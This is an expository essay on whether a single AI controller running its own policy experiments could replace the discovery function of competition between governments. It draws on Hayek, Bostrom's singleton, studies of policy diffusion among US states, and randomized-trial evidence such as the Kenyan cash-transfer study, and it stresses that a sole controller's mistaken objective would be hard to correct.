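# Could one AI controller replace competition between governments with its own experiments?

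## What would a single AI controller have to replace?

Jurisdictional competition is rivalry among governments that set their own rules and can lose people, capital, standing or power to one another. Cities compete for firms, provinces for residents, and countries for both. Many economists and political theorists think this rivalry also helps people find out which laws work, because they can watch several governments try different ones. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that nothing favors learning more than a number of neighboring, independent states joined by trade and policy. He had in mind the Greek cities, which had their own artists and philosophers and disputed one another's claims to be best. Wohlgemuth (2007), in *Learning through Institutional Competition*, builds a modern theory of political learning on Hume's remark.

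A single AI system that governed a whole society would have no such neighbors, but it could run its own experiments, perhaps far more than any government has. Whether those experiments could produce the same knowledge as rivalry between governments depends on what rivalry does, and the most influential account of that comes from economics.

### Competition as a way of finding things out

In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the translation of a lecture he gave in German in 1968, the economist Hayek (2002) treated competition as a procedure for discovering facts that without it "would remain unknown or at least would not be used." He compared markets to races, exams and poetry prizes, which would be absurd if the organizers already knew the winner. Textbook models assume that everyone already knows which goods people want, what they cost to make and which methods are best. If they did,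 competition would be a wasteful way of adjusting to those facts. Hayek argued that competition is worth the considerable resources it uses only because nobody knows them all.

Much of this knowledge consists of skills that people could not describe in detail or report to a government agency, such as a knack for noticing a certain kind of opportunity. They use these skills only when they learn from prices what others want and how urgently, so nobody could have collected the knowledge beforehand with a questionnaire. Competition must therefore also disappoint some people. When it works, some plans fail, and the outcome differs from anything that anyone would have aimed at.

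Hayek acknowledged that nobody can test how well competition discovers facts in the cases where competition is worth having. A tester would need to know all the facts there were to find, then count how many the competitors found. An experimenter can set up an artificial situation where those facts are already known, but then the contest uncovers nothing new and is hardly worth running. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and Hayek believed that the history of civilization settles that comparison "emphatically" in competition's favor. He made the same argument about science. No one can prove scientifically that the scientific method beats its alternatives, and people trust it because of its record.

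Because of this corollary, nobody can list the discoveries that rival governments would have made and check whether the AI made them too. Nor can defenders of competition show that rival governments find most of what there is to find. Both sides have to rely on the record of each method and on reasoning about how each one works.

### From firms to governments

*Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Vanberg and Kerber, 1994) extends the argument of Hayek's lecture from markets to governments. A government drafting a bankruptcy law, much like a firm with a new product, has to guess, because it cannot know beforehand which rules will solve a problem or even what its citizens will regard as a problem tomorrow. When several governments try different rules, those with better rules tend to attract workers and investment from the others, which then come under pressure to copy the leaders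 or think of something even better. Competition's role in revealing previously unknown facts about policies and institutions is called its discovery function.

In American air travel, for example, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes on flights between states for about four decades. Texas and California left airlines that flew only within their own borders largely unregulated, so people could compare the two systems. Law & Liberty's *Hayekian Sifting*, an essay on competition among countries, credits that comparison with helping to move first the Board and then Congress to deregulate airlines nationwide, which Congress did in 1978. Nobody had designed the comparison, and Congress could have ignored it, but the evidence from the two states made that harder.

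A bad policy can come to light through several channels, and they differ a good deal in how well they work.

Exit means leaving one jurisdiction for another, or moving capital out of it. Leaving a government is harder than switching stores, because a resident has to move house and often gives up property, along with local knowledge and skills that are worth less in the new place. Vanberg and Kerber concede that this makes exit a weaker discipline than shopping, but they add that the few people who can move easily may be enough to worry a government, and that capital moves more easily than its owners do. According to Wohlgemuth, when investment and skilled workers leave, those who stay earn less and withdraw their support from politicians, who also have less tax money with which to please them. But someone who leaves has rejected a whole package of taxes, schools and laws, so the government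 must guess which part drove them out.

Even if nobody moves, voters who see better results across the border can hold their own politicians to that standard. Economists call this yardstick competition. Wohlgemuth expects it to work best where people can also leave, because anyone thinking of moving has a reason to study the alternatives.

Imitation spreads one government's discoveries to others, but it has problems. The evidence is often ambiguous, and the officials who decide what to copy may not put the flourishing of individuals first. A law that worked in one country may clash with another country's legal system, so borrowing it successfully often requires new invention. Governments may also prefer to free-ride, waiting for others to try something new.

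The last tests are decline and conquest, which can reach a government that ignores everything else. They are crude. Law & Liberty doubts that military strength has any necessary connection with how well people live, and asks whether anyone would want Sparta to defeat Athens. Vanberg and Kerber argue more generally that governments can compete by governing well, but also by subsidizing exports, using force or restricting their citizens' movement, and that the rules of the competition determine which of these succeeds. Whatever survives has coped with its surroundings, but it may not be desirable.

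Wohlgemuth argues that the main advantage of having several governments is that they can run experiments at the same time. A single state has one set of laws in force at a time, so its citizens learn by trying one policy, regretting it and replacing it with another. An opposition party can propose alternatives, but people can't see them in practice. When a central authority imposes one policy everywhere, its mistakes are harder to spot because there is nothing to compare them with, and by the time they are discovered they have harmed the whole population. Wohlgemuth's extreme example is communism.

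### Five jobs

Vanberg and Kerber describe competition as three steps taken from evolutionary theory: variation, selection and retention. Dividing the work further, into five jobs, makes it easier to compare rival governments with an AI. The airline case shows all five.

1. Producing variation: someone has to do things differently. Texas and California did, by leaving alone what Washington controlled.
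2. Trying it out. Real airlines had to carry real passengers under the looser rules.
3. Judging the results, which in this case fell to passengers, and later to regulators and legislators.
4. Spreading what works. Congress did this when it extended deregulation to the whole country.
5. Correcting the judge. The Board's own system was one of the two under comparison, and the evidence against it came from flights that the Board did not control.

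Correcting the judge is the easiest of these to overlook, because nobody is assigned to do it. In a market, customers are the final judges of a product, whatever its maker believes. Similarly, a ruler who misreads the results of a policy may lose people and money to rulers who read them better, even if the ruler still believes the policy is working.

### The controller and the singleton

A controller here means a single AI system with secure authority over a whole society and no rival able to overrule it. People who think about advanced AI discuss this idea. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), for example, contrasts futures in which one artificial general intelligence controls everything with futures in which many such systems hold a more or less stable balance.

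The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier introduced a wider term, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton might be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Even a moral code could count if it enforced itself and spread to everyone. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

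Bostrom saw real attractions in a good singleton. It could prevent arms races and solve other problems of coordination that may have no solution among many independent powers. The danger is that it turns out bad. States turn bad too, but when a singleton does, a whole civilization goes with it. Bostrom listed what limits the damage when a single state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system:

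- Other states may overtake it.
- They may invade or intervene.
- Some of its people may emigrate.
- Technology and science from abroad may filter in.
- More flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution.

He concluded that these protections "would not operate in a bad singleton."

In the same paper, Bostrom wrote that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies, with regional diversity, to reduce this hazard. A superintelligent one might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of something, score them, keep the better ones and vary those again. The first suggestion depends on the singleton being good, and the second on diversity helping it achieve its goals. Bostrom also warned against assuming that a singleton must have the failings of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and lack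 of imagination.

### The proposal and the objection

Supporters of the controller can start from Hayek's concession, in his lecture, that an economy could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire were available at one central point, ready to be entered into a computer. He defended the market on the grounds that no known method meets that standard, and that the market should be compared with methods people actually have. Supporters can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would change which methods people have.

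The controller would have three tools for testing policies. The first is the randomized trial, in which chance decides which people or places get a policy, so that the groups differ on average only in the policy. The second is simulation, in which the controller runs a policy on a model of the society before applying it to real people. The third is deliberate local variation, in which towns or regions keep different rules for years and residents are free to move among them. All three are internal experiments, meaning that the controller designs them, permits them and can end them.

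In its strongest form, the proposal would give better knowledge than rivalry between governments does, with less harm. Rival countries differ in wealth, history and many laws at once, so comparisons between them often stay ambiguous. Assigning policies by lottery removes that difficulty. Vanberg and Kerber admit that politicians may have rather weak incentives to search for new institutions, since a government has no owner who keeps the gains. A controller that cared about the whole society would count every gain, so it would have reason to explore a lot, meaning to try options that currently look worse in order to learn whether they are better. It could adopt a successful policy everywhere the next day, without waiting for a region to go bankrupt or lose a war. Experimenting in parallel also does not seem to require sovereign states. Vanberg and Kerber recommend decentralization *within*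 states because lower levels of government add experiments, and a controller could decentralize as far as it liked.

The main objection is that such experiments would produce knowledge about means but leave the ends fixed. Hayek distinguished an organization, in which someone uses means to serve one ranking of ends, from a market, in which participants pursue their own varied ends. A controller's trial can show which of two school systems better serves the controller's goal. But if communities with different ideas of what schooling is for each run their own schools, they may also learn something about the ends, including things no one had thought to measure.

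The objection also concerns who decides whether a trial succeeded and what follows from it. Rival governments provide many evaluators with some independence from one another, because their errors are partly unrelated and none can overrule the rest. A single controller would choose the measure, interpret the result and decide what happens next. It could appoint a thousand reviewers, but its own judgment would still be final as long as it could dismiss them or set aside their verdicts.

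The most serious objection is that a controller's own experiments cannot expose an error in its objective, as distinct from the means it chooses. A controller that treated exam scores as the whole point of schooling could run ten thousand flawless trials, get steadily better at raising scores, and succeed by its own measure. If one of several competing governments made the same mistake, it could lose families to a neighbor with a better idea of what schools are for.

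## How well do rival governments find good policies?

To replace rival governments, a controller would only have to find good policies at least as well as they do, and they may not do very well. The best-known statement of what they offer comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented in 1932 when the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law restricting who could sell ice. He compared a brave state to a "laboratory" that could test new social and economic policies without risk to the other states. Later justices used the image to defend letting states set their own rules on medical marijuana, assisted suicide and guns near schools, as Cai and Treisman recount in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007).

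Brandeis did not explain why a state would pay for an experiment when most of the benefit goes to other states.

### The cost of going first

Suppose ten districts would each gain 1 from learning whether a new policy works, but the district that hosts the trial would lose 4. No district will run the trial alone, because it would lose 4 to gain 1. Yet the ten together would gain 10, leaving them 6 better off after subtracting the host's loss. Each district would rather free-ride by letting one of the other nine go first.

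The neighbors could solve the problem by paying the host. If each of the nine paid 0.5, the host would gain 1.5 overall and each neighbor would still gain 0.5. But laws are public, so neighbors can copy them without paying. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, mentions a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

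A government may prefer to wait for another to test a policy, even when running the trial alone would be worthwhile. Strumpf modeled two regions that choose between a familiar policy and an untested one in each of two periods. As a simplified example, suppose the untested policy has a 40% chance of being better by 2 per period and a 60% chance of being worse by 2. A region that tries it loses 0.4 on average in the first period. In the second period, it keeps the policy only if it worked, for an average gain of 0.8. The trial therefore has an average net gain of 0.4. But if a similar region next door runs the trial, a region that waits gets the 0.8 without the risk. Both regions therefore have a reason to wait, and if both do, neither learns whether the untested policy is better.

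A central government would count the benefits to both regions. In Strumpf's model, though, it has to use the same policy in both, which works badly if they need different policies. Strumpf found that the central government experiments more than local governments do only if the policy's results in the two regions are similar enough. With more regions, the central government has the advantage in more cases, because free-riding gets worse and a nationwide trial produces more information.

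More experimentation is not always better. In the example above, with two identical regions, a center would gain 0.8 in total by trying the policy in both at once, but 1.2 by trying it in one and extending it to the other only if it worked. Strumpf assumes that a center can't test a policy in one region first, but a controller could.

Strumpf's most favorable result for local governments also assumes that the center can test only one policy at a time. If two untested policies look equally promising, a region whose neighbor tries one learns more by trying the other, so free-riding encourages variety. Strumpf justifies the limit on the center by arguing that constitutions often reserve powers to the states, regions may block trials they dislike, the center may struggle to monitor many policies at once, and central policies in rich countries are usually uniform in practice. A controller could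 overrule a region that objected, and it might be able to monitor thousands of policies. If so, having several candidate policies would no longer favor rival governments.

Strumpf showed that whether political ambition reduces free-riding depends on what voters reward. If voters give higher office to the politician with the most successful new policy, politicians experiment more. If they give it to whoever has the best results today, politicians experiment less, because the familiar policy usually does better in the short run.

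### Who bears the risk

Cai and Treisman reject Strumpf's assumption that a central government must treat every region alike. The British government is one of the most centralized among democracies, yet it ran well over 100 local pilot schemes in about five years, according to a 2003 survey they cite. The survey included a warning that the country might run out of untouched places for tests.

Cai and Treisman therefore let the central government in their model choose a different policy for each of three districts, and studied which policies elections would lead it to choose. Under decentralization, each district elects its own government. Under centralization, candidates compete in one national election and need to win two of the three districts.

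In one of their examples, a successful policy is worth 1 to a district in each of two periods, and a failed one loses it 2. Suppose that a policy that works in one district works equally well in the others, and that a trial has a 40% chance of success. The district that runs the trial expects to lose 0.8 in the first period and gain 0.4 in the second, for a net loss of 0.4. The other two districts can each expect to gain 0.4 by copying the policy if it works. The trial would leave the three districts 0.4 better off in total, but no local government will run it.

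If the chance of success falls to 30%, the host district loses 0.8 on average and the other two gain only 0.3 each, so the trial does more harm than good. A candidate for central office can still beat a rival who promises no trials by promising one in a single district, because the other two districts gain from it and will outvote the host.

Elections can also make the center too cautious, because candidates may spare a district from a useful trial so that its voters can wait for results from other districts. In general, though, Cai and Treisman found too little experimentation under decentralization and too much under centralization. They also expect a center to plan its trials better, because local governments may duplicate one another's work by all picking the policy that looks most promising. To study speed limits, for example, a center could test limits across the whole range, while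 uncoordinated districts might cluster around a few values.

A controller would not need to win two districts out of three, so it would not have this particular reason to sacrifice the third. Its objective would determine whether it counted the losses of the people it experimented on. If it gave some group little weight, it could keep using that group for risky trials, and the group could not vote it out. Cai and Treisman suggest that the main benefit of decentralization may be to *limit* experiments by a central government that is too willing to impose risks on local communities.

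They also question whether American federalism has produced much innovation. Among 30 developed countries, the United States was 23rd to pass national legislation on old-age pensions, disability or benefits for surviving dependents. Counting the first state laws instead would move it up only to about 18th. This is a rough test, since countries adopt such programs for many reasons, but it is some evidence against the view that the states are unusually productive laboratories. Local governments may also innovate first partly because they can block the national government. The Canadian province of Saskatchewan is famous for pioneering public health coverage in the late 1940s, but the national government had been trying to introduce health insurance for years, and a court ruling and resistance from the provinces had stopped it.

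### Experiments designed to be hard to copy

Governments choose whether to experiment and what kind of experiment to run. Callander and Harstad modeled this choice in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013), using two districts that want somewhat different policies, such as more or less market-oriented health systems. Each district picks a policy, decides whether to pay for a trial that may improve it, and then either keeps its own policy or copies its neighbor's. Copying is less attractive the further the neighbor's policy is from what the district wants.

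Callander and Harstad found that self-interested districts may each test a policy that the other will find unattractive, so that the other can't rely on copying and has to run its own trial. They may do this even though it moves both of them away from the policies they want. Ideally, both would test policies a little closer to each other than they would like, so that a success in either district would be useful to both.

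The effect can be large. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a trial costs 0.25 and has a one-third chance of success, and success is worth 1. If the districts' favorite policies are 0.3 apart on the policy scale, the best arrangement is to test policies about 0.17 apart, but districts left to themselves test policies about 0.83 apart.

Callander and Harstad then added a central government that lets the districts experiment, then imposes one policy on both. This turns the trials into a tournament, because the losing district must adopt its neighbor's policy. In the same example, the gap between the two tested policies shrinks to about 0.56. Each district's expected payoff rises from about 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.29 under the best arrangement.

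The tournament helps only when success is fairly unlikely, because otherwise both trials may succeed and the center will throw away a good policy. It also requires that there be few districts and that their preferences not differ much. A simpler remedy needs no uniform policy. If a district that copied a policy paid the right price to the district that invented it, the two could reach the best arrangement while still making their own decisions. Free-riding is therefore a reason to change rival governments' incentives, but not necessarily to replace those governments.

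Callander and Harstad concede that a benevolent and powerful center "could command the districts when to experiment and with which policies," and so achieve the best result. They study a weaker and clumsier center because real ones are like that. An AI controller would have the power by definition, but it would also have to be benevolent and know what each district wants. Callander and Harstad assume the center has that knowledge, but Hayek would have doubted that any center could collect it.

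### Do governments copy what works?

Rival governments can serve as laboratories only if they also learn from one another's results. The broadest recent evidence comes from *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025). It covers 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects such as education, abortion, guns and taxes, and records when each of the 48 contiguous states adopted each one.

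For every year, they tried to predict which of the states that had not yet adopted a policy would do so next. They compared several kinds of similarity: whether earlier adopters were nearby, had similar populations and economies, had voted similarly for president, or had the same party in control of the state government. For each kind, they checked whether adoption among the most similar states was more common than expected by chance.

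From the 1950s to the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy. In the 1970s, a heavy concentration of adopters nearby raised a state's odds of adopting in a given year by about 43%. A similar concentration among states that voted alike raised them by only about 11%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. By the 2010s, nearby adopters raised the odds by about 52%, and adopters among states that voted alike raised them by about 62%. Among states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, adoption by other states under the same party raised the odds by about 90%.

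State decisions about joining Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, have become more partisan. When the program began in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it would join. In the 2010s, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering a new group of people at first, and 90% later. Adoption followed party lines, even though Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit.

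The effect of party control hardly changed when DellaVigna and Kim added surveys of voters' opinions and data on migration between states, to test whether governments were simply giving more divided voters what they wanted. They also found that, since 1990, one party's takeover of a whole state government has added about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leans its way, relative to policies that lean the other way. They found no such effect in earlier decades.

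These results do not show that states learned well before 2000. Neighbors may adopt the same law because one learned from the other, they compete for the same firms or they have the same problems, and DellaVigna and Kim say that the data can't easily separate these explanations. For most of the policies, they also did not know whether the policy worked. They used published economic studies to classify a smaller group, and in that group party politics had become more important to the adoption of both effective and ineffective policies.

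Policies spread faster than they used to. The chance that a state would adopt a given policy in a given year rose from about 3% in the early decades to about 5%. But the share of policies that reached more than 20 states within ten years did not grow. Large or rich states were also no more likely to go first, although one might expect them to be if the cost of experimenting were the main obstacle.

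Other studies have found more direct signs of learning. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 25 years of work in a leading journal on state politics. Some of the studies found that states abandon laws that have failed elsewhere, especially in states with similar politics, and that officials look to states with similar administrative capacity. But reversals spread more slowly than new policies. *Substantive and Political Learning among the US States* (2022) compared different kinds of abortion law from 1993 to 2016 and found that legislators learned from other states about laws with practical effects, such as rules for clinics, but not about more symbolic ones.

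Officials may also avoid evidence they expect to dislike. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Butler and colleagues (2017) described other cities' zoning and foreclosure policies to American municipal officials and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials ideologically inclined against a policy were less willing to learn more about it. Sometimes there is also little evidence to find. In *Mea Culpa?*, James (2021) argues from cases in Texas and Washington that officials admit a policy has failed only where the state can collect the data that would show the failure.

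All of this research underrepresents policies that didn't spread, because scholars prefer to study those that did. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) also showed that the timing of a study can change its results. They analyzed 83 policies that at least 42 states had eventually adopted, and the size, direction and statistical significance of key results changed as they included more adoptions. For instance, early research on medical marijuana found that the policy spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared once later adoptions were included. This is a reason to be careful with the figures for the 2010s, since many policies from that decade may still be spreading.

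### Discoveries that do harm

Even if governments experimented enough and copied whatever seemed to work, they might still spread something harmful. Witt (2011) makes this argument about markets in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*. Witt objects that Hayek's account covers competition over prices and costs but sets aside new technology, whose consequences are hardest to foresee.

Innovation makes some skills and investments worthless, and people can't buy insurance against inventions that don't exist yet. Witt thinks this helps explain why voters support welfare programs, which Hayek tended to dismiss as special pleading by groups protecting their position. Innovation can also cause unexpected physical damage. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons, a family of cheap and versatile chemicals, for refrigerators and hair spray. People learned only years later that the chemicals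 were destroying the ozone layer, so nobody could have taxed or banned the damage beforehand.

Competition can reward a government for policies that harm its neighbors. A government that loosens its pollution rules may attract factories and appear to have found a better policy, while the smoke drifts across its borders. Cai and Treisman found that when policy trials harm outsiders in this way, decentralization can produce more experiments than centralization, but of a kind that makes people worse off overall.

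A follower of Hayek can answer that unforeseeable harm is a problem for every system. A central planner in the 1930s would not have known that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer either, and might have put them in every home. With several governments, some may hold back, and comparing them with the others can reveal the harm sooner. Witt agrees that markets use scattered knowledge better than central planning does, and does not propose banning innovation.

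This answer works well for local harms, such as a bad school curriculum, but less well for damage that crosses borders. A country that refused to use chlorofluorocarbons still lost ozone because other countries used them. A controller that noticed such a harm could stop the practice everywhere without negotiating a treaty, but it could also spread a harmful practice everywhere before anyone noticed.

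### Which of the five jobs rivalry does well

The clearest strength of competition between governments is that it tests policies on real people for years, and a state can begin without its rivals' approval. It is less good at producing a variety of policies to test. Governments have reasons to wait for one another, to try the same promising idea, or to make their policies needlessly hard to copy. How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because nobody can count the trials that governments never ran.

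The American evidence is most discouraging about how well governments judge results and spread what works. States copy one another faster than they once did, but they increasingly copy their political allies. A controller with no party to please could probably do better at both tasks, if it judged results honestly and cared about the people affected.

The three models assume that everyone can see how a trial turned out, and none of them includes a central government that misunderstands what would make people better off. They can therefore show that a central government might find better means to a goal than rival governments do, but not what happens when it has the wrong goal or how that mistake could be corrected.

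Rival governments do not reliably correct their errors either. Some states refused to expand Medicaid for years, even though they could see what happened in states that expanded it. But they could not stop other states from going ahead, so anyone could compare the results. If a single controller rejected the expansion, that comparison would be possible only if the controller chose to let some states try it.

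## What can randomized trials of policies show?

The states that expanded Medicaid already differed in politics, income and much else from those that refused, which makes the two groups hard to compare. A controller could avoid this problem by using a lottery to assign the policy.

### How a trial works

Suppose four towns are considering a job-training program, and we know what percentage of adults in each town would have jobs with and without the program.

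| Town | With the program | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 68 | +2 |
| B | 66 | 60 | +6 |
| C | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| D | 54 | 52 | +2 |

The program raises employment by 2 points on average. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect and write it as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a town's outcome with the program, Y(0) is its outcome without the program, and E is the average over all the towns. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because each town either has the program or doesn't, so either its Y(1) or its Y(0) can't be observed.

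If towns A and B sign up and the others don't, employment will be 68% in towns with the program and 56% in towns without it, a gap of 12 points, 8 of which existed beforehand. If a lottery picks the two towns instead, there are six possible draws, and the average gap across them is exactly 2 points. Each town is equally likely to land in either group, so employment in each group, averaged over the draws, equals what it would be if all four towns were in that group. In symbols, random assignment makes E[Y | program] equal to E[Y(1)] and E[Y | no program] equal to E[Y(0)], and the difference between them is the average treatment effect.

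A lottery among only four towns can still mislead, since the six possible draws give gaps ranging from −8 to 12. With hundreds of towns, the two groups become similar even in ways nobody thought to measure.

*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) describes cases where randomization showed that a simple comparison was misleading. Some American students who won lotteries for places at schools they had chosen did better than students who never entered, but no better than students who entered and lost. The likely explanation is that motivated students enter lotteries. In Kenya, schools that used flip charts had higher test scores than schools that didn't, even after researchers adjusted for other differences, but a randomized trial found that the charts had no effect.

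Researchers should choose Y before the trial starts. If they test a useless policy against 20 unrelated outcomes, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if the policy did nothing. Choosing the outcome in advance prevents this, but the trial then measures only what its designers thought of, which may be the wrong thing. An average can also hide losses, such as those in town C.

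### The case for a central experimenter

Abramowicz and colleagues want governments to use lotteries to test ordinary laws and regulations, including tax and securities rules. An agency proposing a regulation would normally have to present evidence from a randomized trial or explain why it could not run one. Legislators who disagree about a policy's effects could also pass a law that sets in advance which policy will follow from each trial result. Both sides might vote for such a law because each expects the trial to support its view.

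Some people doubt that American states work well as laboratories, because a partisan who dislikes a result can usually attribute it to some other difference between the states. Researchers who study past policies can also choose among many places to compare and factors to adjust for, and they tend to publish the versions that produce striking results. A randomized trial leaves them fewer such choices, and a government can make publication a condition of funding.

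A controller could run randomized trials of policies on a scale that no government has tried. It could give a new bankruptcy law to 200 of 400 regions by lottery, commit to a method of analysis beforehand and publish every failure. Rival governments rarely do this, partly because none of them can assign laws to the others and partly because politicians have little reason to publicize the failure of their own policies.

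A controller could also make participation compulsory. People who volunteer for job training may be unusually disciplined, so a trial on volunteers can overstate the program's effect on everyone else. In 1991, Congress addressed this problem by letting the Labor Department randomly require some people on unemployment benefits to take part in a job-search program.

Wiseman and Owen argue in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that the US federal government already runs experiments that look more like science than the states' do. Their main example is the federal response to the dust storms that stripped topsoil from American farms. The Department of Agriculture built research stations in remote farming areas, where its agents tested ways of protecting the soil and showed them to farmers. A federal jobs program then spread the techniques around the country, with regional variations. The effort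 has lasted nearly a century and produced hundreds of scientific papers. They credit federal money and expertise, as well as central coordination of local work. They do not think that one level of government is always the best experimenter, and in several of their examples states and towns do part of the work.

Abramowicz and colleagues note that randomized policy trials have been much more common in North America than elsewhere, and that federalism may be one reason. Under federalism, states can be randomly assigned to different policies, and they can also run their own trials. A controller could draw its own boundaries, so it would not need existing states for random assignment.

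### When a policy affects people outside the trial

The four-town example assumed that each town's employment depended only on its own program, which is false for many policies. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusually large trial designed to measure how money spreads. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. At the program's peak, the payments amounted to over 15% of annual economic output in the villages that received them.

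The study covered 653 villages in 68 clusters and used two lotteries. The first picked 33 clusters where two-thirds of the villages would get money. In the other 35, one-third would. The second picked which villages in each cluster would get it. The researchers could therefore compare households with many recipients nearby to households with few.

Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same increase as among recipients. A simpler trial that only compared recipients with non-recipients would therefore have suggested that the money had almost no effect. Recipients had spent money at local businesses, which then paid more in wages, while prices rose by only about 0.1%. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy.

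That figure depends on how far the effects traveled. Egger and colleagues counted payments to other villages only within 2 kilometers. Park (2026), in *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, used the lotteries to test this assumption. If only payments within 2 kilometers matter, a household's spending should be unrelated to which villages farther away won. Park found that the two were related, and that a radius of 4 to 6 kilometers fit better for most outcomes. The wider radius lowered the estimate from about $2.50 to $1.60 per dollar. The standard error was 1.10, so the data are also consistent with each dollar adding only a dollar.

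Park also reexamined a trial of a public-works program in India, where the effects reached more than 20 kilometers. About 90% of the income gain came from work outside the program.

With spillovers, a village's outcome may depend on exactly which other villages have the policy. There are more than a million (2^20) ways to assign a policy among twenty villages, and a trial tries only one, so researchers have to assume that most of the differences between assignments don't matter. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) concludes that cash transfers have no single effect. A trial that pays half the households in a village shows the effect of paying half, which may differ from the effect of paying all of them.

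A trial that applies a policy to very few people can also understate the policy's effect. Abramowicz and colleagues imagine a government that exempts a random 1% of adults from the minimum wage. Employers might not change their hiring for so few workers, and the trial could then find no effect even if abolishing the minimum wage for everyone would have a large one.

A controller could vary the share of people covered from 1% to nearly everyone within a region, but not across the whole society, because it has only one society. The Kenyan money came from foreign donors and was too little to affect the national currency or interest rates. A nationwide program would need funding from taxes or debt and might affect the currency and interest rates.

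### When someone else runs the program

A trial tests a policy together with the people who carry it out. Kenya had promising evidence on contract teachers. Schools hire them on short-term contracts to shrink classes and give teachers a stronger reason to perform. In *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested whether the program would still help if the government ran it. The trial took place in 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011. By lottery, some schools got a contract teacher through a nongovernmental organization and others through the government.

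Test scores rose in the first group across diverse parts of the country, but the effect was zero in the second group. Bold and colleagues attributed the difference to the government's difficulty in carrying out the program and to the political forces that the program triggered as it grew.

A controller could avoid part of this problem by having the same administrators run both the trial and the eventual policy. The political part is harder because teachers may tolerate a pilot but resist a permanent change, so a controller would learn how they respond to the permanent change only by making it. People may also behave differently because they know a trial is under way. A company that expects strict safety rules to become permanent if they seem cheap has a reason to make them look expensive. Abramowicz and colleagues think this is a small concern when thousands of companies take part, since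 each has little influence on the result. The concern would be larger in a trial with 40 regional governments.

### Results that shrink

A nudge changes how officials present a choice, such as by rewording a letter about an unpaid bill, without changing the rules or prices. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest American teams that test nudges for governments. In trials published in academic journals, the average nudge made people 8.7 percentage points more likely to do what it encouraged, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials.

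DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap comes from selective publication, which small samples make worse, so most of the gap isn't evidence that policies lose their power outside small studies. Journals had published the successes, including the lucky ones, so the typical nudge was probably never as effective as it seemed. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to predict the government results. In the 2020 version of the study, most of them guessed too high, although people who worked with nudges professionally were almost exactly right.

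The finding therefore supports the case for a controller on one point, since publishing every trial would remove much of the exaggeration. Some would remain, because if a controller runs a hundred trials and adopts the policy with the best result, that policy probably owes its result partly to luck. The controller would have to test it again before trusting the size of the effect.

### Effects that arrive after the trial ends

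GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains that US federal tests of new ways to pay for health care typically last less than ten years. That may be too short for primary care, because prevention takes a long time to save money. The longest such test so far will start in January 2027 and run for ten years, according to Health Capital Consultants' *CMS Innovation Center Announces Six New Payment Models*.

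Testing a policy in many regions can sometimes make up for testing it for only a few years. Suppose a controller wants to know which banking rules prevent crises, and each region has a crisis about once in 25 years. A five-year trial in 400 regions would include about 80 crises, which is enough to learn something. But if crises strike every region at once, there is about an 80% chance that none will occur during the trial.

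Adding more regions to a trial would not produce results sooner for a school reform whose main effects appear when the students are 40. A controller could look at early signs, such as exam scores, but it would have to assume that they predict the later outcome. A controller that never faced an election could also run the trial for 40 years, which few governments could promise to do. By then, the economy that the students were trained for might no longer exist, and the controller would have had to choose school policies for everyone else in the meantime.

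### How many regions would it take?

The examples so far involve single policies. People who value competition between governments often have larger things in mind, such as constitutions and legal systems. These apply to whole regions, so a trial's sample size would be the number of regions, however many people live in each.

The standard deviation measures how much regions differ from one another. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of regions are within one standard deviation of the average. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, at the 5% significance level. If half of N regions get the policy, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about

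(1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√N = 5.6/√N standard deviations.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and 2/√N is the standard error of the difference between the two groups. With 40 regions, the smallest detectable effect is about 0.89 standard deviations, enough to move an average region above roughly 81% of the others. With 400 regions, it is 0.28, enough to move an average region above about 61%. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take more than 3,100 regions, about the number of counties in the United States.

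A small trial can correctly find that a policy works but exaggerate its effect. With 40 regions, an estimate has to exceed about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.3, any significant gain will be at least twice the true effect. Small samples and selective publication together exaggerated the effects of nudges in this way.

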